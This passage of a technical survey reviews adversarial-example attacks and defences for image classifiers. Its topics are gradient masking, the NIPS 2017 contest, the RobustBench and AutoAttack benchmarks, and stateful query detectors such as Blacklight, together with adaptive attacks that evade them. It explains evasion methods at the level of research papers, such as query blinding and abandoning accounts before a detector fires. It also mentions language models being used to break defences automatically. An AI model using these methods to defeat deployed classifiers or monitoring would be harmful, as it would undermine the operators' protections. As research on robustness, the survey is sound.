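| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
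| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The single-step results show gradient masking. An attacker with the weights of the trained Inception v3 caused an error rate of 26.6%, while an attacker without the weights caused 40.8%. Ensemble training reduced Inception ResNet v2's highest error rate under transfer attacks to within 7.4 percentage points of the ordinary network's error rate without an attack.

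Tramèr and colleagues claimed "strong robustness to black-box attacks", but their theorem bounds the error only against future attackers who are, on average, not much stronger than those used in training. The networks stayed vulnerable to white-box attacks that take several steps or begin with a random step. Tramèr and colleagues tested only transfer attacks, and they acknowledged that an attacker who could read confidence scores might estimate the gradient as ZOO does.

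### The MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges

Aleksander Madry's group at MIT took a more expensive route in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It trained networks against projected gradient descent, an iterative attack with a random starting point, to approximate

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ; x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The inner maximum is the worst change within the budget, and training adjusts θ to keep even that loss low. The paper calls its MNIST networks "very robust" and says that its CIFAR-10 networks had not reached the same level.

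The group then invited others to attack both models. It published the architecture and training code but at first kept the weights secret. Entrants submitted test images altered by at most 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and a black-box leaderboard ranked each attack by how far it lowered the model's accuracy. The group later released the weights and opened the models to white-box attacks.

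Two strengths of this design were that outsiders chose the attacks and that the later release of the weights let anyone check whether the defence had depended on secrecy. But the leaderboard had a fixed budget, so it did not measure robustness to larger changes. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) reports that the public MNIST model had 93.71% accuracy under projected gradient descent with an ε of 0.3, and 0.02% with an ε of 0.4.

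### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a larger contest for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference, in which the defences came from outsiders too. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe three tracks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran them on 5,000 new photographs that they had kept secret. For each batch of 100 images they drew an ε of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 at random. An attack program had 500 seconds per batch and could not query any defence. Every defence then had to classify the output of every attack, and its score was its average accuracy:

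score(d) = (1 / |A|N) · Σ_a Σ_k 1[ d(a(x_k)) = y_k ],

where A is the set of attacks and N the number of images.

The final round drew 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. One team from Tsinghua University, TSAIL, won all three tracks. Its untargeted attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, against 34.6% for the best attack that the organisers had supplied as a baseline. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) presents the method, which attacks a combination of eight public models at once and keeps a running total g of past gradients:

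g ← μ·g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,  x ← x + α·sign(g).

A single large step is often too crude to fool even the source model, while ordinary iterative attacks fit that model so closely that their examples fail on other models. Keeping a running total of gradients steadies the direction of the steps, and the examples transfer better.

The contest's organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against its single worst attack, which did not count towards the ranking:

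| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL: denoiser | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim: random resizing and padding | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| erko: median filter | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Rafael Moraes: random changes to the image | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Baseline: ensemble adversarial training alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

One attack made the winning defence fail on 88% of the images, but this had little effect on its average score. The published totals imply that 145 attacks counted towards the score, so an attack that cut a defence's accuracy from 95% to 12% lowered its average by only about 0.6 percentage points. Many of the 145 attacks were also weak, and the targeted ones in particular rarely transferred. The defence in 24th place would have come first if defences had been ranked by their worst result.

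According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), TSAIL trained its winning denoiser to remove the changes made by 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterative attacks on groups of models, and many entrants submitted attacks of that type. This overlap probably explains why the denoiser did so well on average and so badly against its worst opponent.

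Kurakin and colleagues argue that a contest is less conclusive than a proof but simulates real security much better than a test by a defence's own developers. That is fair, since the attackers were independent and had a reason to win, but they couldn't adapt to defences they had never seen. The defence in 24th place made random changes to each input before passing it to the same public model that served as the baseline. Its worst result was 53.6%, compared with 1.9% for the baseline. Attackers had been able to build their examples on the public model alone, and the contest could not show how much of the difference would remain once they knew about the random changes.

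### What stronger attacks did to ensemble adversarial training

The baseline, an ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, finished first of 70 submissions in the first development round, with an average of 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, which let attackers use its gradients. Most of the top defences used it as a component, but by the final round its own average had fallen to 77.3%, and its worst result was 1.9%.

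Publication explains much of this fall, but not all of it. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, averaged gradients over seven models, including the released network, and over small random distortions of the image. He then tested his examples on two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks that he had left out of the attack. At an ε of 16/255, the examples fooled these networks on 62.76% and 58.11% of the images. Tramèr and colleagues had measured worst-case error rates of about 34% on the same networks, including the roughly 24% of images that the networks got wrong without an attack. The two tests used different images, but the gap is large. The original tests had included iterative attacks, which transferred poorly at the time, but within months competitors had found ways to make them transfer.

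### Seven of nine defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed how common gradient masking had become. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, another leading conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attackers but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for masking that follows from a defence's design. Within the limits set in each defence's own paper, the new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

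The paper distinguishes three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient and gives a remedy for each:

- Shattered gradients arise when a defence uses an operation that has no useful derivative, such as rounding. If a preprocessing step g changes the image only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but treats g as the identity when computing the gradient. The estimate is inexact but good enough over many steps.
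- Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices. The attacker averages the gradient over many of them.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs an optimisation loop on each image, which amounts to an extremely deep network. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

Random resizing and padding, which had come second at NIPS, was one of the six. Its developers had reported that attackers who knew about the random layers still could not break the defence completely. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced its accuracy to 0% at an ε of 0.031 by averaging gradients. They had full access to the weights and tested the random layers without the adversarially trained network used behind them in the contest. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the contest score, but it does show that the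 layers did not remove the adversarial examples.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the Madry group's method kept 47% accuracy at an ε of 0.031, in line with its published claims. The other kept 15% at an ε of 0.015.

The paper also lists signs that a defence is masking its gradients. One is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, as Square Attack later did on some benchmarks. An attacker with the weights can also run the black-box attack, so the white-box result must overstate the model's robustness. Other signs are that a single-step attack beats an iterative one, that random sampling finds adversarial examples the gradient-based attack missed, and that raising ε, or even removing the limit on it, does not increase the success rate as it should. The Inception v3 model trained on single-step attacks had shown two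 of these signs a year earlier, when transferred examples beat the white-box attack and a random step followed by one gradient step beat two gradient steps.

### How much a black-box result was worth

Tramèr and colleagues advised researchers to always test against both white-box and black-box attackers, and later guidelines and leaderboards adopted this advice. A defence can do well against black-box attackers either because it removed the adversarial examples or because the attackers used poor surrogates. The ensemble-trained baseline looked excellent in August 2017 but ordinary in October. Without a white-box test, nobody could have told from the August score which explanation was right.

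There were serious arguments for aiming only at black-box security. Most companies do not publish their models' weights, as Chen and colleagues pointed out when they proposed ZOO, and a defence doesn't have to withstand attacks that nobody can carry out. Tramèr and colleagues regarded white-box security as the stronger goal but called black-box security "a reasonable and more tractable goal" for deployed models. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* left ensemble adversarial training out of its nine cases because that method's developers claimed only black-box security. Kurakin and colleagues noted that denoising fails against a white-box attacker who knows about it, but can work in practice against a black-box attacker.

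The reply is sound but incomplete, because hidden weights protect a model only if the attacker cannot build a similar one. Huang fooled two networks without using their weights, and it probably helped that his surrogates included one trained by the same published method. The NIPS scores also came only from attackers who could not query the defences, so the scores do not show how the winning defences would have fared against ZOO.

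## 2019 to 2021: the first shared benchmarks

After the 2017 contests closed, new defences had no common test. In 2019 a group led by Ling released DeepSec, a platform that ran many attacks against many defences. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google, published a critique the same year. According to Croce and colleagues, he objected that DeepSec averaged results across attacks instead of reporting the worst one, tested defences against kinds of changes to the input they had not been trained for, and allowed excessively large changes.

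Carlini and eight co-authors also wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines that all the later benchmarks cite. Carlini et al. ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and to be suspicious when a black-box attack beats a white-box one. They also warn that gradient-free attacks often fail simply because a defence is random.

### Curves in place of single scores

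*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) tests 15 attacks against 16 models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. Two of the models are ordinary networks that serve as baselines. Ten of the attacks are black-box: four transfer-based, four score-based and two decision-based.

For each attack and model, they drew two curves. The first plots accuracy against the perturbation budget ε, with the number of steps or queries fixed. To draw it, they searched for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image, then counted how many images withstand the attack at each ε. The second plots accuracy against the number of steps or queries, up to 20,000 queries per image, with ε fixed. It can distinguish a defence that fails after 10 steps from one that lasts for 100, even if both end at zero accuracy.

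The table gives accuracies for seven of the CIFAR-10 models at one point on these curves, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Model | No attack | Transfer (DIM) | Score-based (NES) | Score-based (NATTACK) | White-box (BIM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.6% | 73.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-AT: the Madry group's adversarial training | 87.3% | 70.0% | 65.5% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
| TRADES: a later form of adversarial training | 84.9% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 56.8% |
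| Convex: training for a certified budget of 2/255 | 66.3% | 55.3% | 44.0% | 33.1% | 34.3% |
| RSE: noise inside the network, predictions averaged | 86.1% | 60.2% | 79.7% | 48.6% | 23.5% |
| ADP: three networks trained to differ | 94.1% | 73.4% | 12.1% | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 80.9% | 61.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Random self-ensemble (RSE) had by far the best result against NES, an attack that estimates a gradient from random directions. But it fell 7 percentage points behind TRADES against NATTACK, which instead learns a probability distribution around the image from which a random sample is likely to fool the model. The median change needed to fool RSE was 0.293 (about 75 brightness steps) with NES and 0.031 (about 8 steps) with NATTACK.

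Dong and colleagues think that RSE's random outputs made the estimated gradients useless. The attack settings in their appendix support this. NES compared scores at points 0.001 to either side of the image and divided the difference by 0.002, which multiplies any noise in the scores by 500. NATTACK sampled much further from the image, so the same noise probably mattered less.

One of the benchmark's main findings is that randomised defences are more robust to query attacks. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Dong and colleagues corrected for randomness only in the white-box attacks, where the correction brought RSE down to 23.5%. None of their query attacks averaged repeated answers, although they did call for query attacks that can handle randomness.

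The curves also cross. With no perturbation, PGD-AT is more accurate than TRADES (87.3% against 84.9%), but at 8/255 under NATTACK it is less accurate (48.6% against 55.8%). Under white-box attacks the curves cross a second time, with TRADES ahead at an ε of 0.05 and behind at 0.15. Which model looks more robust therefore depends on the perturbation size tested. Dong and colleagues report similar reversals in many other settings, and advise researchers to publish whole curves.

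The transfer results are the least informative. The ordinary network kept 73.3% accuracy, more than PGD-AT, although NES reduced it to zero. The choice of surrogate explains this. Dong and colleagues built the examples on TRADES (and on PGD-AT when TRADES was the target), because examples from the other models rarely fooled these two. Croce and colleagues later found that examples built on robust networks transfer poorly to non-robust ones, so the test was weaker for targets without adversarial training. An attacker would pick a surrogate to suit the target, so a fairer test would try several on each target and report the lowest accuracy.

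On ImageNet, where the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-152, the two randomised defences again did better than the others in most tests with score-based and decision-based attacks. One of them was random resizing and padding, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already reduced to 0% accuracy with white-box access.

Dong and colleagues used each developer's own code and trained model. This avoided the implementation errors that Carlini had found in DeepSec, but the defences ran on different networks. PGD-AT and TRADES used a large Wide ResNet, RSE used the older VGG design, and DeepDefense, the eighth CIFAR-10 model, used a network with only five layers. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from the networks. Croce and colleagues add that the benchmark left out several of the best defences and attacks of its time, and that in a few cases it measured higher robustness than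 the defence's own paper had claimed.

### Surrogates trained on the defence's answers

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, asked how much recent defences help against transfer attacks. Their group tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and put almost all of them on the same network for each dataset. They compared two attackers:

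- The pure black-box attacker has the defence's training images with their original labels and trains a surrogate on them. This attacker never queries the defence before submitting the final images, so the surrogate is the same whatever the defence is.
- The adaptive black-box attacker discards the original labels, sends the training images to the defence and records the labels it returns. The surrogate then learns to imitate the defence, mistakes included. The attacker enlarges the training set over four rounds with the method of Papernot and colleagues.

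Both attackers then run six white-box attacks on the surrogate, each in a targeted and an untargeted version. Each enlarging step doubles the set, so an attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has 400,000 labelled images by the fourth round. Labelling them takes many queries, but the attacker does it only once and can then attack any number of images. Square Attack, at 10,000 queries per image, would use 400,000 queries on 40 images.

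"Adaptive" has a narrower meaning here than in the work of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. This attacker uses the same procedure against every defence and doesn't need to know how any of them works.

The table shows the gain in defence accuracy, D − V, in percentage points. D is the percentage of adversarial examples that the defence handles correctly, and V is the same percentage for the undefended network. The attacker is adaptive, has all the training data, and uses the untargeted momentum attack with which TSAIL had won in 2017. Under this attack, V was 25.9% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on Fashion-MNIST.

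| Defence | Gain, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy change | Gain, Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz-8: eight networks must agree, or the input is rejected | +66.7 | −17.1 | +80.9 | −15.8 |
| Odds: rejects inputs whose scores react unusually to noise | +31.9 | −21.4 | +2.4 | −18.1 |
| BaRT: random series of image changes (best version) | +18.4 | −17.7 | +30.6 | −15.4 |
| Feature distillation: modified JPEG compression | +13.8 | −21.5 | −4.3 | −8.2 |
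| ComDefend: compresses and rebuilds the image | +8.4 | −4.3 | +7.4 | −0.5 |
| Distribution classifier: judges many resized copies | −1.0 | −9.6 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Error-correcting codes: networks vote on a code word | −3.0 | −3.7 | +7.4 | −1.4 |
| ADP: three networks trained to differ | −11.2 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| k-WTA: keeps only the largest activations in a layer | −12.4 | −5.3 | −4.8 | −0.5 |

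On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points under every attack. The exceptions were BUZz and Odds on CIFAR-10, and BUZz and BaRT on Fashion-MNIST. However, some of the attacks were too weak for any defence to gain 25 points. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network already withstood at least 77.7% of the examples from eight of the twelve attack versions, so no defence could gain more than 22.3 points against those. The finding for CIFAR-10 therefore rests on the other four versions, all untargeted. These left plenty of room for improvement, but most of the defences still gained less than 25 points.

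BUZz had by far the highest defence accuracy on both datasets, reaching 92.6% on CIFAR-10. Mahmood and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the defence rejects the image, so defence accuracy is not the same as robust accuracy, and a defence that rejected everything would score 100%. BUZz-8 labelled only about 76% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its robust accuracy in the usual sense can't be higher than that. The same research group had also designed BUZz against this attacker, and it took the attack settings from its own BUZz paper. This doesn't make the measurement wrong, but the test conditions favoured BUZz.

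Rejection also helps BUZz and Odds by leaving the attacker less data to train the surrogate. A rejected image comes back without a class label, and the attacker in this benchmark discards it. Mahmood and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could learn something from the rejections instead.

The difference between the two attackers matters most for the weakest defences. Against the pure attacker, ADP, k-WTA and the undefended CIFAR-10 network all kept about 38% accuracy. Against the adaptive attacker, the undefended network kept 25.9%, ADP 14.7% and k-WTA 13.5%. A benchmark with only the pure attacker would have shown that ADP and k-WTA didn't help, but not that they were worse than no defence when the attacker could make queries.

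Training data helped the attacker about as much as queries did. The undefended network's accuracy was 79.3% when the adaptive attacker had 1% of the data, and it fell to 59.7%, 42.6%, 39.2% and 25.9% as that share rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The pure attacker, which had all the data but made no queries, reduced accuracy to 38.4%, slightly lower than the adaptive attacker did with 75% of the data.

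A gain is only meaningful alongside the undefended network's accuracy. Over the same range, BUZz-8's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 92.6%, yet its gain grew from 20.0 to 66.7 points because the undefended network's accuracy fell much further.

Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that rely on queries alone, arguing that a little randomness is enough to defeat them. This is a poor reason, because NATTACK had cut RSE to 48.6% despite RSE's randomness, and five of the nine defences aren't random. The benchmark shows how these defences fare against surrogates, but it can't predict their performance against Square Attack.

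### RobustBench and AutoAttack

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, is a permanent leaderboard. Its attacker has full knowledge of the model, and the test is AutoAttack, whose four parts run in this order:

1. Projected gradient descent that sets its own step size and maximises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss.
2. The same attack with a loss built from differences between scores. The loss stays the same if the model multiplies all its scores by a constant, so a defence can't weaken the attack that way.
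3. A targeted version of FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
4. Square Attack, the only black-box part.

None of the four attacks needs tuning by hand, so everyone runs the same test. The organisers repeat the evaluation instead of relying on the developers' figures. If another attack gets a lower result, the leaderboard shows that result in a separate column as the best known robust accuracy.

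On most ranked models, Square Attack succeeds on hardly any of the images that the first three attacks fail on, so it is mainly useful for flagging possible gradient masking. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, AutoAttack warns that the result may be unreliable.

A k-WTA network prompted the warning. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%. Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the reduction, which suggested that the other three attacks were relying on misleading gradients. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. In 2021 the network was the only entry with a warning.

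RobustBench excludes three kinds of model:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for instance because they round their inputs. The attacks that get round this have to be adjusted to each defence.
- Models with any randomness in their predictions, because averaging over the randomness often works for the attacker but is not always enough.
- Models that run an optimisation loop on each input, because computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or very expensive.

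Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these kinds usually make attacks harder to run without removing many adversarial examples. They accept that randomness can bring real robustness and that their rules may bias the leaderboard, but they chose to include only defences they could score reliably. They promise to relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists.

The rules and the white-box attacker keep most black-box defences off the leaderboard. Defences that add random noise break the rule on randomness. A stateful detector doesn't fit the format, because its answer depends on earlier queries as well as on the image. A wrapper that alters scores but keeps the top label might be eligible if it is deterministic and has usable gradients, but it wouldn't improve the model's result. An attacker with the weights can attack the model underneath, and every image that fools the model also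 fools the wrapped version.

Adversarially trained models qualify for the leaderboard and fill its top places. In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 66.56% and a clean accuracy of 92.23%. It used extra training images, and the best entry without them had a robust accuracy of 64.58%. The leaderboard doesn't show how these models would do against Square Attack alone, because that attack runs only on images where the other attacks have failed. Researchers have since run black-box attacks on many of these models.

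The closest thing to a black-box leaderboard at the time was the one Jinghui Chen and Quanquan Gu built around RayS, their decision-based attack. Croce and colleagues criticise it because the accuracies it reports tend to be higher than those in the defences' own papers. The objection is fair if these accuracies are meant to estimate robustness to any attack, but accuracy under a good label-only attack is more relevant to a provider who returns only labels.

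### Why a fixed test is not enough

If a test is public and fixed, developers can build a defence that passes it without being robust. Tramèr and colleagues, who hold that adaptive attacks can't be automated, state this as an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can design a non-robust defence that stops it. RSE's result against NES is a mild example of this.

Their evidence is the thirteen defences they broke in 2020. They chose these to illustrate different ideas and reported every one they chose. By then nearly all defence papers tested against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017 and about a third in 2018. But many reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

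Four of the thirteen defences were also in Mahmood's benchmark. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of ADP from 48% to 0% at an ε of 0.01, error-correcting codes from 57% to 5% at 0.031, and Odds to 0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained k-WTA network fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left a comparable network with 18.50%, and still 7.40% with the extra restarts.

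The attack on ADP required no new idea. Its developers had run gradient attacks for only ten short steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and three repetitions lowered it to 7%. A different attack then succeeded on the remaining images. The attack on Odds required insight into the defence, which compares an image's scores before and after adding noise and assumes that noise affects adversarial examples differently from ordinary images. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took an ordinary image of another class and adjusted the attacked image until its scores matched, so that noise would affect it as it does an ordinary image.

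Some defences kept their accuracy above zero. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 15% at 8/255. Removing the reconstruction step didn't help the attackers, which suggests that the underlying network had become somewhat robust. Mixup Inference, which blends each input with other images, was combined with adversarial training. The combination fell from 57% to 43.9%, only slightly above the 42.5% for adversarial training alone.

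All thirteen defences claimed white-box robustness, so these attacks don't refute any claim about black-box attackers. But the k-WTA attack estimated gradients from score differences instead of using the network's own gradients. It used 20,000 nearby points at each of 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image. An attacker who can read the scores could do the same with enough queries.

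Fixed tests are still useful because they take little effort to run, anyone can repeat them, and AutoAttack brought almost every model it was tried on below its published accuracy. An adaptive attack depends on the skill and patience of the person who designs it, so a defence may survive because its evaluator gave up early. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack and also accept adaptive attack results from outsiders. Tramèr and colleagues would keep standard attacks as a sanity check and put the results in an appendix. They point out that AutoAttack had only partly succeeded on two defences that they broke completely, and that it can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject inputs.

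Language models offer another way to automate this work. The public website *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* holds logs of attempts by GPT-4o, o1 and several versions of Claude Sonnet to break defences, and sorts the defences by whether an attack succeeded. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so a defence that survived their attacks may not survive those of late-2026 models. The argument of Tramèr and colleagues is strongest against tools that run the same attack on every defence. It is weaker against a system that can follow the method they describe using themselves, which is to read a defence's code, form a hypothesis about its weak point and write an attack to test it.

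## Since 2019: detectors that remember earlier queries

The shared benchmarks of 2019 to 2021 test a defence on one image at a time, but a provider also knows what users sent earlier. Stateful detectors use this history. They can work because query attacks send many nearly identical images, which most ordinary users don't.

### Why query attacks leave a trace

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) gives two reasons why the queries in an attack are similar. A query attack moves in small steps, so each image differs little from the one before. At each step the attacker also has to sample images around the current one to find out which way to go, and this takes many queries if the model returns only labels. With its default settings, the label-only version of NES picks four points close to the current image and estimates the scores at each point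 from the labels of 50 images around it. A single gradient estimate therefore takes 200 queries, and most pixel values differ between them by less than one brightness step.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) measured the distance between consecutive queries in eight attacks on ImageNet. On average, it was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two randomly chosen photographs.

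### The 2019 detector

Chen, Carlini and Wagner built the first stateful detector for adversarial examples. It works as follows:

1. The service stores the recent queries of each account.
2. A small neural network, the encoder, turns every image into a list of 256 numbers.
3. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances to the new one.
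4. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query as part of an attack.
5. The service clears the account's history and bans the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query gave them away.

The encoder is there because raw pixel distance is easy to fool. Rotating an image slightly changes thousands of pixel values, though a person would call it the same picture. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on pairs of images with the loss

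L = ‖e_i − e_p‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e_j − e_n‖²).

Here e_i and e_p are the encodings of an image and an altered copy of it, and the first term pulls them together. The second term pushes the encodings of two different images, e_j and e_n, at least a distance m apart.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if one user sent them all in random order. That would be about 50 false alarms over 50,000 harmless images, and they accept that a real service may need a lower rate.

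In targeted tests with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, NES and the Boundary Attack both succeeded on every image despite the detector. NES needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, and every account requires a credit card or a phone number, producing one adversarial image becomes expensive.

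These counts depend almost entirely on the length of the attack. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out that the detector can fire at most once every k + 1 queries, where k is the number of neighbours it compares. With k = 50, it could have fired at most about 6,376 times for NES and 289 times for the Boundary Attack, so it fired at practically every opportunity. An attack that needs fewer queries needs fewer accounts. Li and colleagues show an attack that finished after 328 queries and six detections. An attacker who abandons each account before its fiftieth query never triggers the detector.

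Chen and colleagues also tested their detector against attackers who knew about it. They introduced query blinding, in which the attacker alters each query, for instance by changing its brightness, so that the queries look unrelated but their labels still help the search. Some alterations made the NES attack fail, and all of them caused at least a hundred detections on average. Against the stronger alterations, the encoder produced six to eight times as many detections as raw pixel distance.

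### Blacklight and the move to a shared memory

The 2019 detector assumes that accounts are costly. Li and colleagues reject this assumption, because attackers often control many accounts, and their own detector, Blacklight, ignores accounts altogether. It compares each query with those of every user:

1. Blacklight adds a secret random pattern, the salt, to the image and rounds the pixel values coarsely: Q(x) = ⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / q⌋, with q = 50 by default. Very small changes mostly disappear in the rounding.
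2. It lays the pixel values out in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it. (For ImageNet and MNIST the window is 50 values long.) A CIFAR-10 image yields 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. It puts each window through a one-way hash function, which produces a number that nobody can feasibly trace back to the pixels.
4. It keeps the 50 largest numbers as the image's fingerprint and stores them.
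5. If the fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any stored one, Blacklight rejects the query. Otherwise the model receives the original image and answers as usual.
6. It empties the store periodically, for example once a day.

Two nearly identical images share most of their windows, so most of their 50 largest hashes also match. An attacker who doesn't know the salts can't predict which windows will end up in the fingerprint.

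A fingerprint takes up at most 1.6 kilobytes, so a million of them need less than 2 gigabytes. Li and colleagues cite 300 million images a day for Facebook, which would produce about 480 gigabytes of fingerprints daily. Looking up a small image among a million fingerprints took 4 to 8 milliseconds. When they put a million queries into a single account of the 2019 detector, each lookup took 12 seconds, which is too slow for that detector to simply pool its accounts.

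Li and colleagues ran eight attacks on four image datasets, with up to 100,000 queries per image, and let the attacker continue after every ban or rejection. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results.

| Attack | Queries flagged, 2019 detector | ASR, 2019 detector | Queries flagged, Blacklight | ASR, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 1.8% | 97% | 98.3% | 0% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 1.7% | 100% | 97.1% | 0% |
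| SurFree (labels only, no gradient estimate) | 1.9% | 100% | 96.8% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 86% | 64.4% | 0% |

Attackers who switched accounts succeeded exactly as often against the 2019 detector as against an unprotected model. Blacklight stopped all eight attacks on all four datasets. It flagged most of them after 2 to 8 queries, but took 18 to 42 to flag the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image very different from the original and approaches it slowly. The Boundary Attack never succeeded, even with a million queries per image.

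Blacklight's headline score is a detection rate of 100%, meaning that it flagged at least one query of every attack before the attack finished. Detection rate is a poor measure of protection. The 2019 detector would also have a high detection rate, because it first flagged these attacks after 52 to 54 queries on average, far sooner than most of them could finish, yet it prevented none of them. The share of an attack's queries that the detector flags is a better measure, provided that the service refuses to answer flagged queries. The attack success rate with the detector switched on is the best of the three, because it also reflects whether the answers that got through were useful to the attacker.

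### False alarms and ordinary traffic

A detector that rejected everything would stop every attack, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless queries it flags, matters as much as its success against attackers. Blacklight's was below 0.1% on the four test datasets. Li and colleagues then tried collections that are closer to real traffic:

- A million ImageNet training photographs gave 0.37%.
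- Photographs from the website Flickr, 80,000 for each of 20 search words, gave 0.37% on average. The rate ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail".
- About 550,000 frames from YouTube videos of celebrities gave 1.74%.

Exact duplicates were first removed from the Flickr and YouTube collections. Blacklight would have flagged all 33,227 duplicates in the YouTube collection, and counting them would raise the rate from 1.74% to about 7.3%. A service could avoid these alarms by repeating its earlier answer to an exact copy, which gives an attacker no new information, but it would have to distinguish exact copies from near copies.

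At 300 million images a day, even a rate of 0.37% means 1.1 million wrongly rejected images. The rate would probably be higher at that scale, because each new image could accidentally match more stored fingerprints, and Li and colleagues never stored more than about a million. Each mistake harms the user much less, though, because their system rejects single queries instead of banning accounts.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analyse the trade-off between detection and false alarms mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. A detector that flags queries with only a rough resemblance to earlier ones catches more attacks, but it also flags more ordinary images that happen to look alike. They derive upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of image-comparison methods and confirm the trade-off in experiments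 with several datasets and detectors. Before this work, developers had mostly chosen their similarity thresholds by trial and error.

### Attacks that learn from rejections

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight themselves against an attacker who knew the exact rounding step and window settings, but not the salts. The attacker could change every window just enough to avoid a match, but had no success in 100,000 queries because changes that large made the model's answers unhelpful for the search. They concluded that an attacker has to choose between avoiding detection and making progress.

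Blacklight did worse in some of their tests. When they tripled the usual ℓ2 budget, it detected only 55% of HopSkipJumpAttack runs. Lowering the match threshold from 25 to 15 raised detection to 80%, but with a false-positive rate of 0.74%. They also considered a hypothetical attack that gets perfect gradients from its queries. Blacklight missed 19% of runs when this attack used projected gradient descent.

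Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that the attacker doesn't have to choose. They tested four detectors:

| Detector | Whose queries it compares | How it compares them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 detector | One account's | Neural encoder, 50 nearest queries | Ban |
| Blacklight | Everyone's | Hashes of pixel windows, nearest query | Reject |
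| PIHA | Everyone's | Hashes of colour and texture patterns, nearest query | Reject |
| IIoT-SDA (for malware) | One account's | Neural encoder, 11 nearest queries | Reject |

Feng and colleagues first confirmed that standard attacks had a 0% success rate against Blacklight, even with query blinding. Then they adapted six attacks, including Square Attack, NES and HopSkipJumpAttack. The adapted attacks use early queries, and any rejections or bans that follow, to learn roughly how different images must be to avoid detection. They then search with queries that are just different enough. On several datasets, the best adapted attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against each of the four detectors, including the strongest, where the rate had previously been close to 0%.

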